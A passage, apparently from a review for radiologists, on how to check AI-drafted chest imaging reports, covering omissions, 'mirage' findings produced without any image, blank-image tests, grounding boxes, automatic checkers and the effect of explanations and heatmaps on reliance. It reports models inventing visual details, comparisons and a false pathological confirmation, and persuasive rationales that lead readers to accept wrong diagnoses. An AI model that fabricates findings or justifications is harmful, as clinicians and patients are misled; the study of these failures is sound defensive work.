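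Omissions are common too. In *Bridging semantics and clinical fidelity* (Alzughaibi, 2026), one radiologist reviewed 100 reports written by RadVLM, a publicly released chest X-ray model. About 23 missed a subtle or borderline abnormality, and 19 left out details such as size or location or attached them wrongly. Another 12 raised an unnecessary alarm, six gave the wrong side, and five reversed a negative statement or the degree of certainty. Some reports had several faults, and the counts are approximate because there was only one reviewer.

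Radiologists also miss findings and report false ones. Huang, Zhu and Ni (2026), in *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, cite a large study in which readers noted a missed finding in 18.5% of their ratings of AI reports and 17.8% of their ratings of radiologists' reports. For false findings, the figures were 11.3% and 9.7%. The review covered 101 studies, but only six gave clinically interpretable results on such errors, and none of the 101 had a low risk of bias.

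### Clear writing and accurate writing

Lim and colleagues compared five models on chest X-rays from 478 patients who came to an emergency department in Seoul with fever or respiratory symptoms. Each model received one frontal X-ray, with no history and no earlier image. For each patient, three chest radiologists rated the five drafts and the original radiologist's report without knowing the source of each. The percentages in the table are shares of those ratings. The last column shows how many pneumothoraces each source reported, out of nine confirmed by CT on the same day.

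| Source of report | Content the X-ray could not supply | Unacceptable, clinically significant error | Good or excellent clarity | Pneumothoraces reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 13.9% | 78.1% | 7 |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 5.3% | 82.9% | 7 |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 16.8% | 69.7% | 2 |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 43.0% | 88.0% | 0 |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 25.9% | 88.4% | 4 |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 24.5% | 78.4% | 5 |

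For the first column of percentages, Lim and colleagues counted as invented only content that no single frontal X-ray could supply, such as a measurement, the patient's history or a comparison with an earlier study. The word "unchanged" in the invented case would count, but a false report of a pneumothorax would not. The radiologists' 0.1% was almost guaranteed, because the study excluded patients whose original reports contained comparisons and left reports with measurements out of this count.

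The raters found Lingshu's reports clearer than the radiologists', yet Lingshu missed all nine pneumothoraces and made serious errors most often. MedGemma wrote long lists, with a median of 275 words against the radiologists' five. It made fewer serious errors than Lingshu but had the lowest score for clarity. AIRead was both clear and accurate. A report's fluency is therefore a poor guide to whether its content is right.

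AIRead's lead over the radiologists calls for some caution. At least one of the paper's authors is affiliated with AIRead's maker, Soombit.ai. Trainees wrote some of the radiologists' reports, and some reports dated from a period when a doctors' strike had increased the workload. The other four models are open-source, and the researchers ran them without any local adjustment, so their error rates may be a poor guide to those of a commercial product.

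Alzughaibi found a similar gap between wording and facts in RadVLM's reports on 3,000 X-rays. The study measured how closely the model's summaries resembled the radiologists' in meaning, and how many facts in the detailed findings matched. The correlation between the two measures was only 0.18, so one accounted for about 3% of the variation in the other. The model's summaries were also easier to read than the radiologists', by almost four US school grades.

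A harsher test is to compare a model's reports with one written without looking at the image. In *RadMatch*, Corbière, Machado and colleagues (2026) gave every patient in a dataset the same template describing normal findings, then counted its errors against the radiologists' reports. On one set of hospital chest X-rays, the template had 2.53 significant errors per report and the best model had 2.08. On CT, the models did worse than the template in 38 of 41 tests. They found some real abnormalities but added more unsupported ones. Some of those might be real findings that the radiologist left out, but others could not be. For example, a model called Merlin reported a hysterectomy, the removal of the uterus, in 86% of scans where the radiologist had described a prostate.

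### Why a plausible sentence may not rest on the image

Merlin could not have found evidence of a hysterectomy in those men's scans. Corbière and colleagues attribute such claims to patterns the models learned in training. The word "unchanged" in the invented case came from the same kind of pattern.

*Mirage*, a Stanford study by Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (March 2026), tested the extreme case, in which the model receives no image. The researchers wrote 200 questions about images, such as which type of fracture a chest X-ray showed. They put the questions to general-purpose models, including GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, without attaching any images. On average, the models confidently described visual details more than 60% of the time. With the extra instructions that such tests often include, most of the models did so 90% to 100% of the time. The researchers call these descriptions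 mirages.

The team asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose a missing chest X-ray, brain scan, heart tracing, tissue slide and skin photograph, 200 times each. In these mirages, "normal" was a frequent answer, but the model named a disease more often, and heart attack and melanoma were among the common diagnoses. If an image fails to upload, the model could return an urgent diagnosis rather than an error message.

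Without seeing the images, four models kept on average 70% to 80% of their accuracy across six benchmarks, the standard sets of test questions. Part of this is luck. On yes-or-no questions, a model that scores 80% with images would keep 63% of that accuracy by guessing at random (50 divided by 80). Asadi and colleagues also trained a small text-only model on questions from a chest X-ray benchmark, with the images removed. On questions it had not seen before, it beat the leading image-reading models, and it beat radiologists by more than 10% on average. Luck cannot explain that result, so the wording of the questions and answers evidently held enough clues to answer without the images.

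A high benchmark score is weak evidence that a given sentence in a report came from the image. This doesn't mean that models never use images, and Asadi and colleagues do not claim that it does. They tested models from 2025, which newer ones have since replaced, and a product that drafts reports has a narrower task.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace the problem to the way developers train these models. Training penalises a model for giving a low probability to the correct answer. For an answer A, an image V and a question Q, the extra penalty for ignoring the image, comparing the best possible models of each kind, is

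loss without image − loss with image = H(A | Q) − H(A | Q, V) = I(A; V | Q)

Here H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty, and I is the information the image adds once the question is known. If the question almost determines the answer, I is close to zero, and training hardly distinguishes a model that uses the image from one that ignores it.

Training rewards a model much less for detecting rare findings than common ones, which may contribute to omissions. Suppose that 2% of the X-rays in a training set show a pneumothorax. A model that gives every patient a 2% chance of pneumothorax incurs an average penalty of 0.14 bits, so using the image could reduce the penalty by at most 0.14 bits. For a finding present in half of the X-rays, using the image could reduce it by a full bit.

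Ordinary training sets also contain no blank or mismatched images, so the model doesn't learn to point out that an image is missing. More training of the same kind can make this worse. After Ahmed and colleagues trained one model further on valid images alone, it answered 96% of blank or wrong images as if they were valid, up from 45%. Its accuracy on valid images also rose, so a developer who adapts a general model to radiology could cause the same problem without noticing.

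Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) suggest in *Mirage Probes* that a model may have two separate faults, sometimes answering from habits of wording and sometimes building a false picture internally and answering from that. They found that simple classifiers could often recognise mirage-like answers from a model's internal activity, even when it had received an image. They proposed two faults because the classifiers' success varied between benchmarks, but they have not shown that either fault causes the answers. If they are right, removing giveaway wording from the training data would leave the false pictures in place.

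Ahmed and colleagues also tried to teach models to decline to answer. They mainly did this by pairing each training question in turn with its correct image, a blank image, a wrong image of the same kind and an unrelated image. The model had to answer when shown the correct image and decline otherwise. Across 15 training runs on ten models, the rate of unsupported answers fell from 45–88% to 3–18%.

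The average combines very different results. On one model, the rate for blank images fell from 74% to 0.4%, but for wrong images of the same kind it fell only from 38% to 24%. In a hospital, a system with that record would often describe another patient's chest X-ray as if it were the right one. The training also made the model decline more often when the image was valid, from 3% of the time to 15%, which clinicians may not tolerate for long.

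### Testing with and without the image

A department can adapt these experiments to its own system. It should run them on old X-rays in a test installation, so that no false report enters a patient's record, and include enough abnormal cases for each finding of interest.

The tester changes only the image and keeps the wording of the question the same. *Do Medical Vision Language Models Actually See?* (2026) uses the real image, a plain grey one, one with its pieces shuffled, no image, and a similar-looking image with a different correct answer. The question should not mention that anything is missing. When Asadi and colleagues told GPT-5.1 that there was no image and asked it to guess, it mostly scored lower than when they left the image out without comment. Telling the system that the image is missing could therefore lead the tester to underestimate how much it can answer from text alone.

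The system should decline to answer when the image is grey or missing, and its answer should change when it is given the similar-looking image. Abnormal cases are more informative than normal ones. An unchanged answer on a normal X-ray proves little, because "no pneumothorax" is correct for most patients whether or not the system looks at the image. The tester should also repeat each question several times, because the software picks its words partly at random.

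If a product does not accept a blank image or a free question, the department can instead sort existing drafts by whether the patient had the finding. Corbière and colleagues did this for atelectasis, the collapse of part of a lung. The model CT-CHAT reported atelectasis in 57% of scans where the radiologist had mentioned it and in 49% where the radiologist had not, so the image made little difference. For NV-Reason-CT, the figures were 47% and 11%. CT-CHAT found more true cases, but its reports of atelectasis were much less informative about whether the patient had it.

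Each type of claim needs its own test, because a system that responds to large effusions may still report on small pneumothoraces without relying on the image. To test comparisons, the department can remove the earlier X-ray and keep the current one. If "unchanged" still appears in the draft, the system is producing the word without comparing the two images, as in the invented case.

Passing the test shows that the answer depends on the image, but not that the answer is right. For example, a model might have learned to associate pneumothorax with the chest drains used to treat it. Its answers would change with the image, but it would still miss an untreated pneumothorax.

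### Attaching findings to image regions

In grounded reporting, the system links each finding to a region of the image, usually by drawing a box. Microsoft Research designed MAIRA-2, one of the models in the Seoul comparison, to write such reports. Developers typically train these models on reports for which radiologists have drawn a box on the image for each finding. They add the box's coordinates to the report as extra words, and the model learns to write them in sequence with the finding.

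Researchers score the text and the boxes separately. RadFact, one method for the text, splits the draft and a radiologist's report into single findings and checks whether each finding in one follows from the other. Unsupported findings show up when it checks the draft against the radiologist's report, and omissions when it checks the other way round. For the boxes, a common measure is intersection over union:

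IoU = area inside both boxes ÷ area inside at least one box

A perfect match scores 1, and boxes that do not overlap score 0. If two boxes are the same size but one is shifted sideways by a quarter of its width, the score is 0.75 ÷ 1.25 = 0.6. Sharma and colleagues found the same average overlap between the regions that different radiologists traced on the same X-ray. There is often no single correct box, so a strict threshold would fail boxes that many radiologists would accept.

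When the model has made up a nodule, a box saves time by showing the radiologist where to look. But a correctly placed box does not prove that the sentence is true. In the hypothetical case, "unchanged" would still be false even with a box correctly placed around the base of the right lung. A box around a shadow also doesn't show whether the shadow is fluid, infection or collapsed lung. And since effusions usually collect at the bottom of the chest, a model could write "effusion" and place a plausible box without using the image. The blank-image test also works for boxes.

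Boxes don't help a reader check for omitted findings, which have no box, or negative statements such as "no pneumothorax", which have no particular region to enclose. Grounded training also did not prevent invented content. MAIRA-2 had the highest rate of it among the five models in the Seoul study, though the raters judged only its text. General-purpose models have more basic trouble with location. Sharma and colleagues had three radiologists score how well written reasoning located its findings, on a scale of 1 to 5. GPT-5.2 averaged 4.2 on normal X-rays and 3.4 on abnormal ones, while explanations by human readers averaged 4.9 overall.

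### Automatic checkers

A simple rule can catch some errors without a radiologist. If the system received no earlier study, the rule can flag "unchanged", "improved" or any similar word in the report. This would catch the invented finding in the example, but the rule could not tell whether a comparison was right when an earlier study existed.

*Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows* (Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues, 2026) tested more elaborate checks in a simulation at the Charité hospital in Berlin. Six AI agents completed text-only documentation tasks for made-up patients, such as recording who had been told about a finding. Many cases included a plausible but misleading document, such as a transfer letter that put a pneumothorax on the wrong side. Before the software saved an entry, a set of rules checked, for example, whether the cited source existed and was current. In one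 arm of the study, a language model then compared the entry with the patient's documents.

Without these checks, 19.4% of attempts contained a serious error. With the rules alone, the rate was 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. With the rules and the language model together, it was 13.2%, about a third lower than without checks. When there was a misleading document, 17.4% of attempts still ended in a serious error. The agents had usually opened that document and often cited it as their source. A checker that only tests whether a source supports a claim will miss the error when the source itself is false.

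About two thirds of the blocks were unnecessary. Eminovic and colleagues saw no fall in completed tasks because the agents could revise their entries and try again. In a hospital, though, a person might have to deal with each block. A larger language model was no better as the checker in the two agents they tested it with.

Checking against the image is harder. Ahmed and colleagues tried a filter based on SigLIP, a model that scores how well an image and a text match. At one setting, unsupported answers remained for only 6% of blank or wrong images, but 26% of questions with valid images also went unanswered. The filter tested whether the image suited the question, which is much easier than checking whether every sentence about the image is true. Asadi and colleagues describe a heart-imaging system that compares answers with and without the image before replying. In a companion study, this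 method eliminated mirages without reducing diagnostic accuracy.

To catch an omission, a checker has to look for abnormalities itself. A department could run an older detection product alongside the drafting system to flag any pneumothorax the draft omits. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 X-rays show a pneumothorax, the drafts omit five of them, and the detector has a sensitivity and a specificity of 95%. It would catch nearly all five omissions but also raise 49 false alarms among the 980 patients without a pneumothorax. Catching that many omissions assumes that the detector and the drafting system miss different cases. If both miss a pneumothorax because its edge is faint, the detector will catch fewer omissions and raise just as many false alarms.

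RadMatch, the software used for the comparison with the normal template, can find omissions without reading the image, but it needs a radiologist's report to compare with the draft. It splits both reports into findings, matches them and grades the differences. When radiologists reviewed its decisions, they confirmed 93.6% of the errors it had counted. It tended to overstate their importance, and the radiologists downgraded 25 of the 100 it had graded as significant.

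A department could use a tool like this after the radiologist signs, to learn which errors the drafts contain. But if the radiologist also overlooked the pneumothorax, the draft and the signed report agree, and the tool misses the error. Comparing the draft with findings the radiologist recorded before opening it would reveal errors the radiologist might otherwise have copied, but not errors that both made independently.

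### An order for checking

These weaknesses suggest an order: search the image, verify each sentence, and then look for what no sentence mentions.

The recordings by Sharma and colleagues support a wide initial search. Readers used a cursor to trace the areas they were considering, and the researchers grouped the readers by how much of the image they covered. Those who searched broadly agreed with the original report 78% of the time, against 68% for those who searched narrowly. The original report was one radiologist's opinion, and better readers may search more widely, so searching broadly may not explain the whole difference. The order of the search is also relevant to the invented case. Readers tended to begin near the centre of the chest and reached the outer upper lungs and the lower corners, where a small pneumothorax or effusion may show, only after making 40% to 48% of their marks.

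The radiologist in the invented case should therefore follow the edges of both lungs before opening the draft, and note "right effusion, left pneumothorax".

Clinicians check a draft finding such as "Right pleural effusion, unchanged" one claim at a time. In this example, they can see the effusion on the X-ray, and the side marker confirms that it is on the right. For "unchanged", they look for an earlier study and either write a real comparison or delete the word. They also ask whether they would have stated the finding with the same certainty.

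Then they compare their own notes with the draft and add the missing pneumothorax. Checking the sentence has drawn their attention to the right lung, so they finish by checking the areas the draft does not mention, including the left lung, the bones and the area below the diaphragm. This also gives them a last chance to find the pneumothorax before signing if they missed it in the first search.

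## Judging the reasons the system gives

Many systems give a reason along with a conclusion, such as a few lines of argument, a ranked list of possible diagnoses, a citation or a heatmap (a coloured overlay meant to show which parts of an image influenced the model's output). In the invented case, the system might support "Right pleural effusion, unchanged" by saying that fluid blunts the angle at the base of the right lung and that the earlier X-ray looked the same. The statement about the fluid is true, but the system never received the earlier X-ray, and claiming to have compared the two makes the conclusion seem better supported than it is.

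The reasons a system gives can help clinicians notice its mistakes or make those mistakes more convincing, and average accuracy does not show which happens. If a system is right 80% of the time, anything that makes clinicians follow it more often will tend to raise their average accuracy, even if they also accept more of its mistakes. Researchers therefore have to look separately at the cases where the system was wrong.

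### Three ways to present a diagnosis

In late 2025, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 published cases (*The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, 2026). Each case had a short description and one or two CT or MRI images, and the radiologists typed a diagnosis instead of choosing from options.

The researchers randomly assigned the radiologists to four groups. Twenty-four worked alone. The others saw output from GPT-4, which newer models have long since replaced. Of these, 24 saw a brief answer, 30 saw a ranked list of five diagnoses with a short justification for each, and 23 saw step-by-step reasons leading to a single diagnosis (a "chain of thought").

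Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons scored 12.2 percentage points higher than those who worked alone. The gains from the other two formats were smaller and could be due to chance. The ranges in the table's last two columns cover cases with sound explanations and cases with flawed ones.

| What the radiologists saw | AI's own accuracy | Gain over working alone, in points (95% confidence interval) | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
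|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brief answer | 75% | 5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list | 65% (first diagnosis) | 2.5 (−4.0 to 9.0) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 (5.3 to 19.2) | 91–94% | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues think the step-by-step reasons worked because radiologists could see where the AI had gone wrong. The last column supports this only when the step-by-step reasons are compared with the ranked list. Radiologists who saw a brief answer followed wrong diagnoses about as rarely as those who saw every step, so the steps did not make errors easier to catch than the brief answer did.

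Part of the advantage came from the AI being more accurate when it wrote out its steps. It got one more case in 20 right than when it answered briefly. If radiologists followed that extra correct diagnosis nine times in ten, it could account for up to 4.5 of the 7.2 points separating the two groups' scores.

Spitzer and colleagues checked for this in two ways. First, they ran a regression that adjusted for whether the AI's diagnosis and explanation were correct, and radiologists still did better with the step-by-step reasons. Second, they looked only at cases where the AI was right in all three formats or wrong in all three. Radiologists scored 94.0% on those cases with step-by-step reasons, 95.8% with the list, 89.6% with the brief answer and 77.6% alone, and the step-by-step reasons no longer had a significant advantage. The researchers point out that this second check discards the cases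 where the AI's help made the most difference. The format may well have helped, but 12.2 points is too high an estimate of its effect.

The figures on wrong diagnoses are also based on few cases. Of the 20 cases, the AI was wrong on four with step-by-step reasons, five with the brief answer and seven with the list. At least three of the list's seven mistakes were on cases that the step-by-step version got right, so the groups didn't all face the same errors.

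Even so, the list's failures are a reason for caution. In three of the seven, the correct diagnosis was second on the list, and radiologists still mostly chose the first. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that people who see five possibilities think less about a sixth. That could explain the failures where the correct diagnosis was missing from the list, but not the three where it was included.

Another result suggests that the radiologists were not checking the steps closely. When the step-by-step version gave a correct diagnosis, they followed it 94.0% of the time if its reasoning was flawed and 90.8% of the time if its reasoning was sound. They may have recognised the diagnosis from the images and ignored the reasoning.

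An example from the paper shows that one step in the AI's reasoning can be empty even when others are sound. A woman has a mass behind one eye and tumours in her liver, and the AI correctly diagnoses a melanoma of the eye that has spread. Under the heading "Pathological Confirmation", it writes that surgeons removed the eye, partly to obtain tissue for diagnosis. Neither the AI nor the case description gives a result from that tissue, so the step confirms nothing. A radiologist who copied this step into a report would have claimed a laboratory confirmation that nobody had supplied.

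### Well-argued mistakes

A team led by Jiyoung Song at Seoul National University Hospital looked more directly at how persuasive the reasons were. AuntMinnie's *Model confidence, reader expertise affect reader-LLM collaboration* describes the study, which appeared in *Radiology* in August 2026. Ten readers evaluated 100 chest cases on X-ray, CT, MRI or PET with help from one of two set-ups. In one, GPT-5 worked from radiologists' written descriptions of the images and was right 76% of the time. In the other, the older GPT-4o worked directly from the images and was right 27% of the time. According to RT Medical's *Expertise is what separates help from trap*, the readers first worked through the cases unaided and chose from a set of possible diagnoses.

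In one case, a 50-year-old woman with a lump in her chest wall had a solitary fibrous tumour of the pleura, the lining around the lung. The model suggested synovial sarcoma, a type of cancer, and supported this with a description of the mass that scored 4 out of 5 for quality. Four of five readers accepted the wrong diagnosis. In another case, a model correctly identified a fungal infection and gave an excellent rationale. Three of five readers had been wrong on their own, and all five were right after reading it.

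Song and colleagues summarised such effects across the study as odds ratios. The odds of an event are the probability that it happens divided by the probability that it does not:

odds = p ÷ (1 − p)

An odds ratio is the number by which the odds are multiplied when something else changes. The odds ratio for accepting a wrong suggestion was 1.71 when rationales were better written. If readers accept 30% of wrong suggestions when the rationale is poor, the odds are 0.30 ÷ 0.70 = 0.43, and multiplying by 1.71 gives 0.73. A probability equals the odds divided by one plus the odds, so readers would accept 0.73 ÷ 1.73 = 42% of wrong suggestions when the rationale is better written. That increase of 12 points would be smaller if readers were already accepting most of the wrong suggestions. From 80%, the same ratio leads to 87%.

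A ratio below 1 means lower odds of accepting a wrong suggestion. The ratio was 0.54 for readers with more expertise, which would reduce the share of wrong suggestions accepted from 30% to 19%. A well-written rationale would raise an expert's share to about 28%, roughly cancelling out the effect of expertise. Readers who were more confident in their own judgement also accepted fewer wrong suggestions (ratio 0.80).

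Better rationales also lowered the odds that readers would reject a correct suggestion (odds ratio 0.79), which would reduce a 30% rejection rate to 25%. With these assumed starting rates, a better rationale would lead readers to accept about 5 more of every 100 correct suggestions and about 12 more of every 100 wrong ones. It would do more good than harm only if the model is right more than about 72% of the time. GPT-5 with its written descriptions would be just above that threshold, and GPT-4o would be far below it.

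These sums illustrate how the ratios work and are not forecasts. AuntMinnie gives the ratios without their units, so 1.71 could be the effect of one extra point for quality or of a larger step. The models also wrote the rationales themselves. A model's rationale for a wrong diagnosis is probably best when the diagnosis is plausible, and readers might have accepted such a diagnosis even if the model had given only a single line. Researchers would have to attach good and bad rationales to the same wrong suggestion to separate the effect of the writing from that of the mistake's plausibility.

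Citations seem to have a similar effect. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports an experiment in which 46 physicians answered questions about cases alone and with a language model. The model's help raised their accuracy from 70.8% to 82.6%. When physicians had been wrong on their own and the model was right, they took its advice 34% of the time without a supporting citation and 77% with one. Automation bias, measured by how often they gave up a correct answer when the model was wrong, rose from 8% without a citation to 65% with one.

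Explanations can also help people follow correct advice without measurably helping them catch mistakes. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that participants followed from 69.9% to 74.6%, but the share of wrong advice that they overrode hardly changed, from 40.0% to 37.7%. The overall result still counts as more appropriate reliance.

### What heatmaps add

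Most research on explanations in medical imaging concerns heatmaps, usually from systems that classify an image and write no prose. Grad-CAM, the commonest method, uses one of the network's last layers, where the image has become a coarse grid of features. For each feature, the software works out how strongly a small increase would raise the score for the diagnosis. It then adds the features up at each place in the grid:

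heat at a place = the positive part of Σ (effect of feature k on the score × strength of feature k at that place)

The software colours the result and stretches it over the original image. A warm-coloured patch shows roughly where the features that raised the score are, but not what they are.

*Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, distinguishes between plausible and faithful explanations. An explanation is plausible if it fits what a clinician would expect, and faithful if it reflects what the model computed. A heatmap that highlights the chest drain of a patient with a pneumothorax may be implausible but faithful, in which case it shows that the model has learned the wrong thing. A heatmap is more dangerous if it highlights the right part of the lung but has little to do with the model's calculation, because a clinician can't tell it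 from a faithful one by looking.

AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes the most encouraging result, from a study that Filippo Pesapane led at the European Institute of Oncology in Milan. Six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms three times, at least a month apart: first unaided, then with an AI system's recommended BI-RADS category, and then with both the category and a Grad-CAM heatmap. The researchers had secretly moved 30% of the recommendations by one category. When the AI's recommendation came first, the radiologists showed automation bias in 65 of 180 altered cases (36.1%) without heatmaps and 32 of 180 (17.8%) with them.

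In another 180 readings of altered cases, the radiologists made their own assessment before seeing the recommendation. They switched from a correct first answer to the wrong recommendation in 33.9% of these readings without heatmaps and 17.2% with them. Reading the images first therefore gave little protection on its own in this experiment.

The raw counts give an odds ratio of 0.38 for automation bias. After statistical adjustment, Pesapane and colleagues put it at 0.56 (95% confidence interval 0.44 to 0.71), which is still a substantial effect and would bring 36% down to about 24%.

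Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, found much less. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease each were to be a cause. They all saw predictions from both a standard AI model and a deliberately biased one, and a randomly chosen half also saw heatmaps.

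Clinicians were 73.0% accurate without AI. The standard model raised that by 2.9 points without heatmaps and 4.4 with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without heatmaps and 9.1 with them. Heatmaps reduced the loss by 2.3 points, which could be due to chance (95% confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2). The interval includes benefits large enough to be useful, but even a 7.2-point benefit would leave clinicians about 4 points less accurate than they were without AI.

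One biased model rated pneumonia as likely in patients aged 80 or over. Its heatmaps highlighted irrelevant signs such as low bone density, as Malcom and Smith explain in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. A clinician who saw the bones highlighted could have asked what they had to do with pneumonia, but only if they knew that a model can learn to rely on such signs. Two thirds of the participants did not know that AI could be biased by patients' demographics, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*.

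The wider literature is closer to Jabbour's result than to Pesapane's. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations. Of the 33 that measured trust directly, 24 found that explanations increased it. Only six directly tested whether explanations stopped clinicians from accepting wrong predictions. Two of these found a benefit, two found harm, one found no effect and one had mixed results. If explanations increase clinicians' trust in a system without helping them catch more of its errors, clinicians are less able to challenge it.

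The review also describes an experiment with 92 radiologists and 2,760 decisions, in which heatmaps, with or without numerical details, did not reduce reliance on wrong suggestions. In another study, 35 neurosurgeons diagnosed brain scans with 82.5% accuracy alone, 87.7% with an AI prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The gain from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant, and 31% of the changes the heatmaps prompted were for the worse.

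### Pointing at the image or showing an example

A heatmap is a local explanation, meaning it concerns the patient's own image. A global explanation describes how the system works in general, for instance by showing a textbook example of the diagnosis for comparison. In 2022, researchers compared the two kinds in a study of 220 US physicians, of whom 132 were radiologists and most were still in training. The physicians read eight chest X-rays with advice from a simulated AI system that was right on six and wrong on two. Three radiologists had prepared the explanations by hand, using a box around the suspicious area for the local kind and a typical example for the global kind.

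When the advice was correct, the physicians made the right diagnosis 92.8% of the time if they saw a box and 85.3% if they saw an example. When the advice was wrong, they were right 23.6% of the time with a box and 26.1% with an example, a difference that could easily be due to chance. They also followed the advice faster when it came with a box, whether it was right or wrong. The experiment had no group without explanations, so it cannot show whether either kind was better than none.

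One of the eight X-rays showed a left pneumothorax. Of the 155 physicians whose advice named it, 144 got the diagnosis right, compared with only 11 of the 58 whose advice named pneumonia in the left lower lung instead. The box or example that came with the pneumonia advice gave most of those 58 no reason to look elsewhere, and the invented patient faces the same danger.

### Why the results conflict

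Much depends on whether the reader can check the reason. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the US law school entrance test, with help from a model that was right 60% of the time. When they saw only the model's answer, they agreed with 62.5% of its correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its mistakes. With written explanations from the model, they agreed with 89.2% and corrected 47.5%. Here the explanations helped participants reject wrong answers, but participants still failed to correct more than half of the mistakes.

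A reader can check an LSAT argument from the text alone, but checking an argument about a scan requires the training to recognize the features and knowledge of which diseases produce them. In Song's sarcoma case, the rationale described a well-defined mass that took up contrast dye strongly and unevenly. If all of that was visible on the scan, looking again would only have confirmed the description. The mistake was in inferring the diagnosis from those features, and a reader has to know the alternative diagnosis to question that inference.

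This fits with Song's finding that expertise protects readers, and it might partly explain why the two heatmap studies differed. Pesapane's readers were breast radiologists looking at mammograms, whereas Jabbour's were general hospital clinicians whose job does not include reporting X-rays. But expertise can't be the whole explanation. The heatmaps did not help the 92 radiologists, and in Milan the least experienced readers gained the most, with automation bias falling from 41.7% to 20.0%. The Milan comparison is weak, though, because there were only two readers at each level of experience.

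The planted errors also differed. Pesapane's team moved a recommendation by one category, so the right answer was always next to the wrong one. If they left the heatmap unchanged, it would sometimes have contradicted the altered recommendation. A reader might have seen a raised category with no highlighted area to justify it. When a real system makes a mistake, the heatmap and the recommendation come from the same faulty calculation and are more likely to agree. Jabbour's biased models were closer to that situation, since their heatmaps showed what the models had used.

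Everyone in Milan saw the heatmaps in the third session, on mammograms they had already read twice and after seeing the AI make the same mistakes once. They may have trusted it less in that session even without heatmaps. Jabbour and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing at random who saw heatmaps. They also had 457 participants rather than six, so their result deserves more weight on whether heatmaps protect against bad advice. Pesapane's result is a good reason to repeat the experiment with heatmaps shown in a random half of each session and with errors the AI made itself.

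The choice of comparison affects the verdict on written reasons in the same way. In Spitzer's experiment, step-by-step reasons cut the acceptance of wrong diagnoses by half or more compared with a ranked list, but made little difference compared with a brief answer.

### What a good reason is worth

A good reason is evidence that a conclusion is right only if the system gives good reasons more often when it is right than when it is wrong. In terms of odds:

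odds that it is right, given a good reason = odds that it is right × (share of right conclusions with a good reason ÷ share of wrong conclusions with a good reason)

A convincing reason is evidence that a conclusion is right only if the system gives such reasons more often for right conclusions than for wrong ones. If a system is right 80% of the time, the odds that a given conclusion is right are 4 to 1. If it gives a convincing reason for 90% of its right conclusions and 60% of its wrong ones, a convincing reason raises those odds to 4 × 0.9 ÷ 0.6 = 6 to 1, or about 86%. If it gives convincing reasons equally often for both, the probability stays at 80%. Fluent models tend towards the second case, and they can write a detailed reason even when they have received no image.

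A bad reason is more informative. With the same invented figures, 10% of the right conclusions and 40% of the wrong ones come with a poor reason, so a clinician who spots one should lower the odds that the conclusion is right to 4 × 0.1 ÷ 0.4 = 1, a probability of 50%. That is a strong reason to look again, but not to reject the conclusion outright. The melanoma diagnosis, for example, was correct even though its "confirmation" contained no result.

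A reason is therefore useful for what it gives the clinician to check. In the invented case, the radiologist can see that the angle of the right lung is blunted and ask whether anything besides fluid, such as old scarring, would look like that. They can also check the mention of an earlier X-ray. A reason that offers nothing to check, such as "the overall appearance is typical", shouldn't change their mind in either direction.

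The system explains only the findings it has written, so its reasons won't lead the radiologist to the left pneumothorax it omitted. Readers in Spitzer's and Song's experiments had to name a diagnosis rather than complete a report, so neither experiment shows whether a well-argued draft makes an omission harder to notice. It plausibly does, because assessing the argument about the right lung takes time and attention that the radiologist also needs for the left.

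The evidence favours step-by-step reasons over a ranked list, as long as the steps refer to things the clinician can verify. It does not show that step-by-step reasons expose mistakes better than a brief answer does, and they are about three times as long. A heatmap or box is useful for showing where to look, but clinicians shouldn't treat it, or a citation that nobody has opened, as support for the diagnosis.

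Ud Din and colleagues see more promise in formats that make the clinician compare. Both studies in their review that found improved safety used such formats. One showed 16 clinicians similar earlier cases, and the other gave ten clinicians the arguments for and against a diagnosis, a format its designers called "judicial". A third kind, the counterfactual, shows the smallest change to the image that would have reversed the model's conclusion. In a randomized comparison, 118 people understood counterfactuals better than heatmaps and trusted them more, but they were not medical experts, and greater trust does not prove that a format is safe.

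These studies are small, and Spitzer's ranked list is another reason to be cautious about them. That list also included arguments against the less likely diagnoses, but it placed them below the system's first choice, which radiologists mostly accepted. A fair contrast would have to include an argument against that first choice. For "unchanged", the argument would be one line stating that the system had received no earlier X-ray.

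## Asking the system follow-up questions

Clinicians can ask the system about a specific point they doubt, which its written explanation may not cover. For example, if a draft report uses the word "unchanged" without giving a reason, the radiologist can ask for one. Clinicians can also ask where a finding is, what else could explain it, or what evidence would change the conclusion. Each reply may give them something specific to check.

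Questions can also help radiologists find omissions, which the explanations in a draft cannot do. If a radiologist asks the system to describe the edges of both lungs, it has to generate a description, and a false description is easier to notice than the absence of one.

In a conversation, the system may also drop a correct answer because the clinician mistakenly disagrees, or keep a wrong answer and produce new, plausible reasons for it. Either way, the clinician can become more confident in a mistake.

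### Whether questioning exposes mistakes

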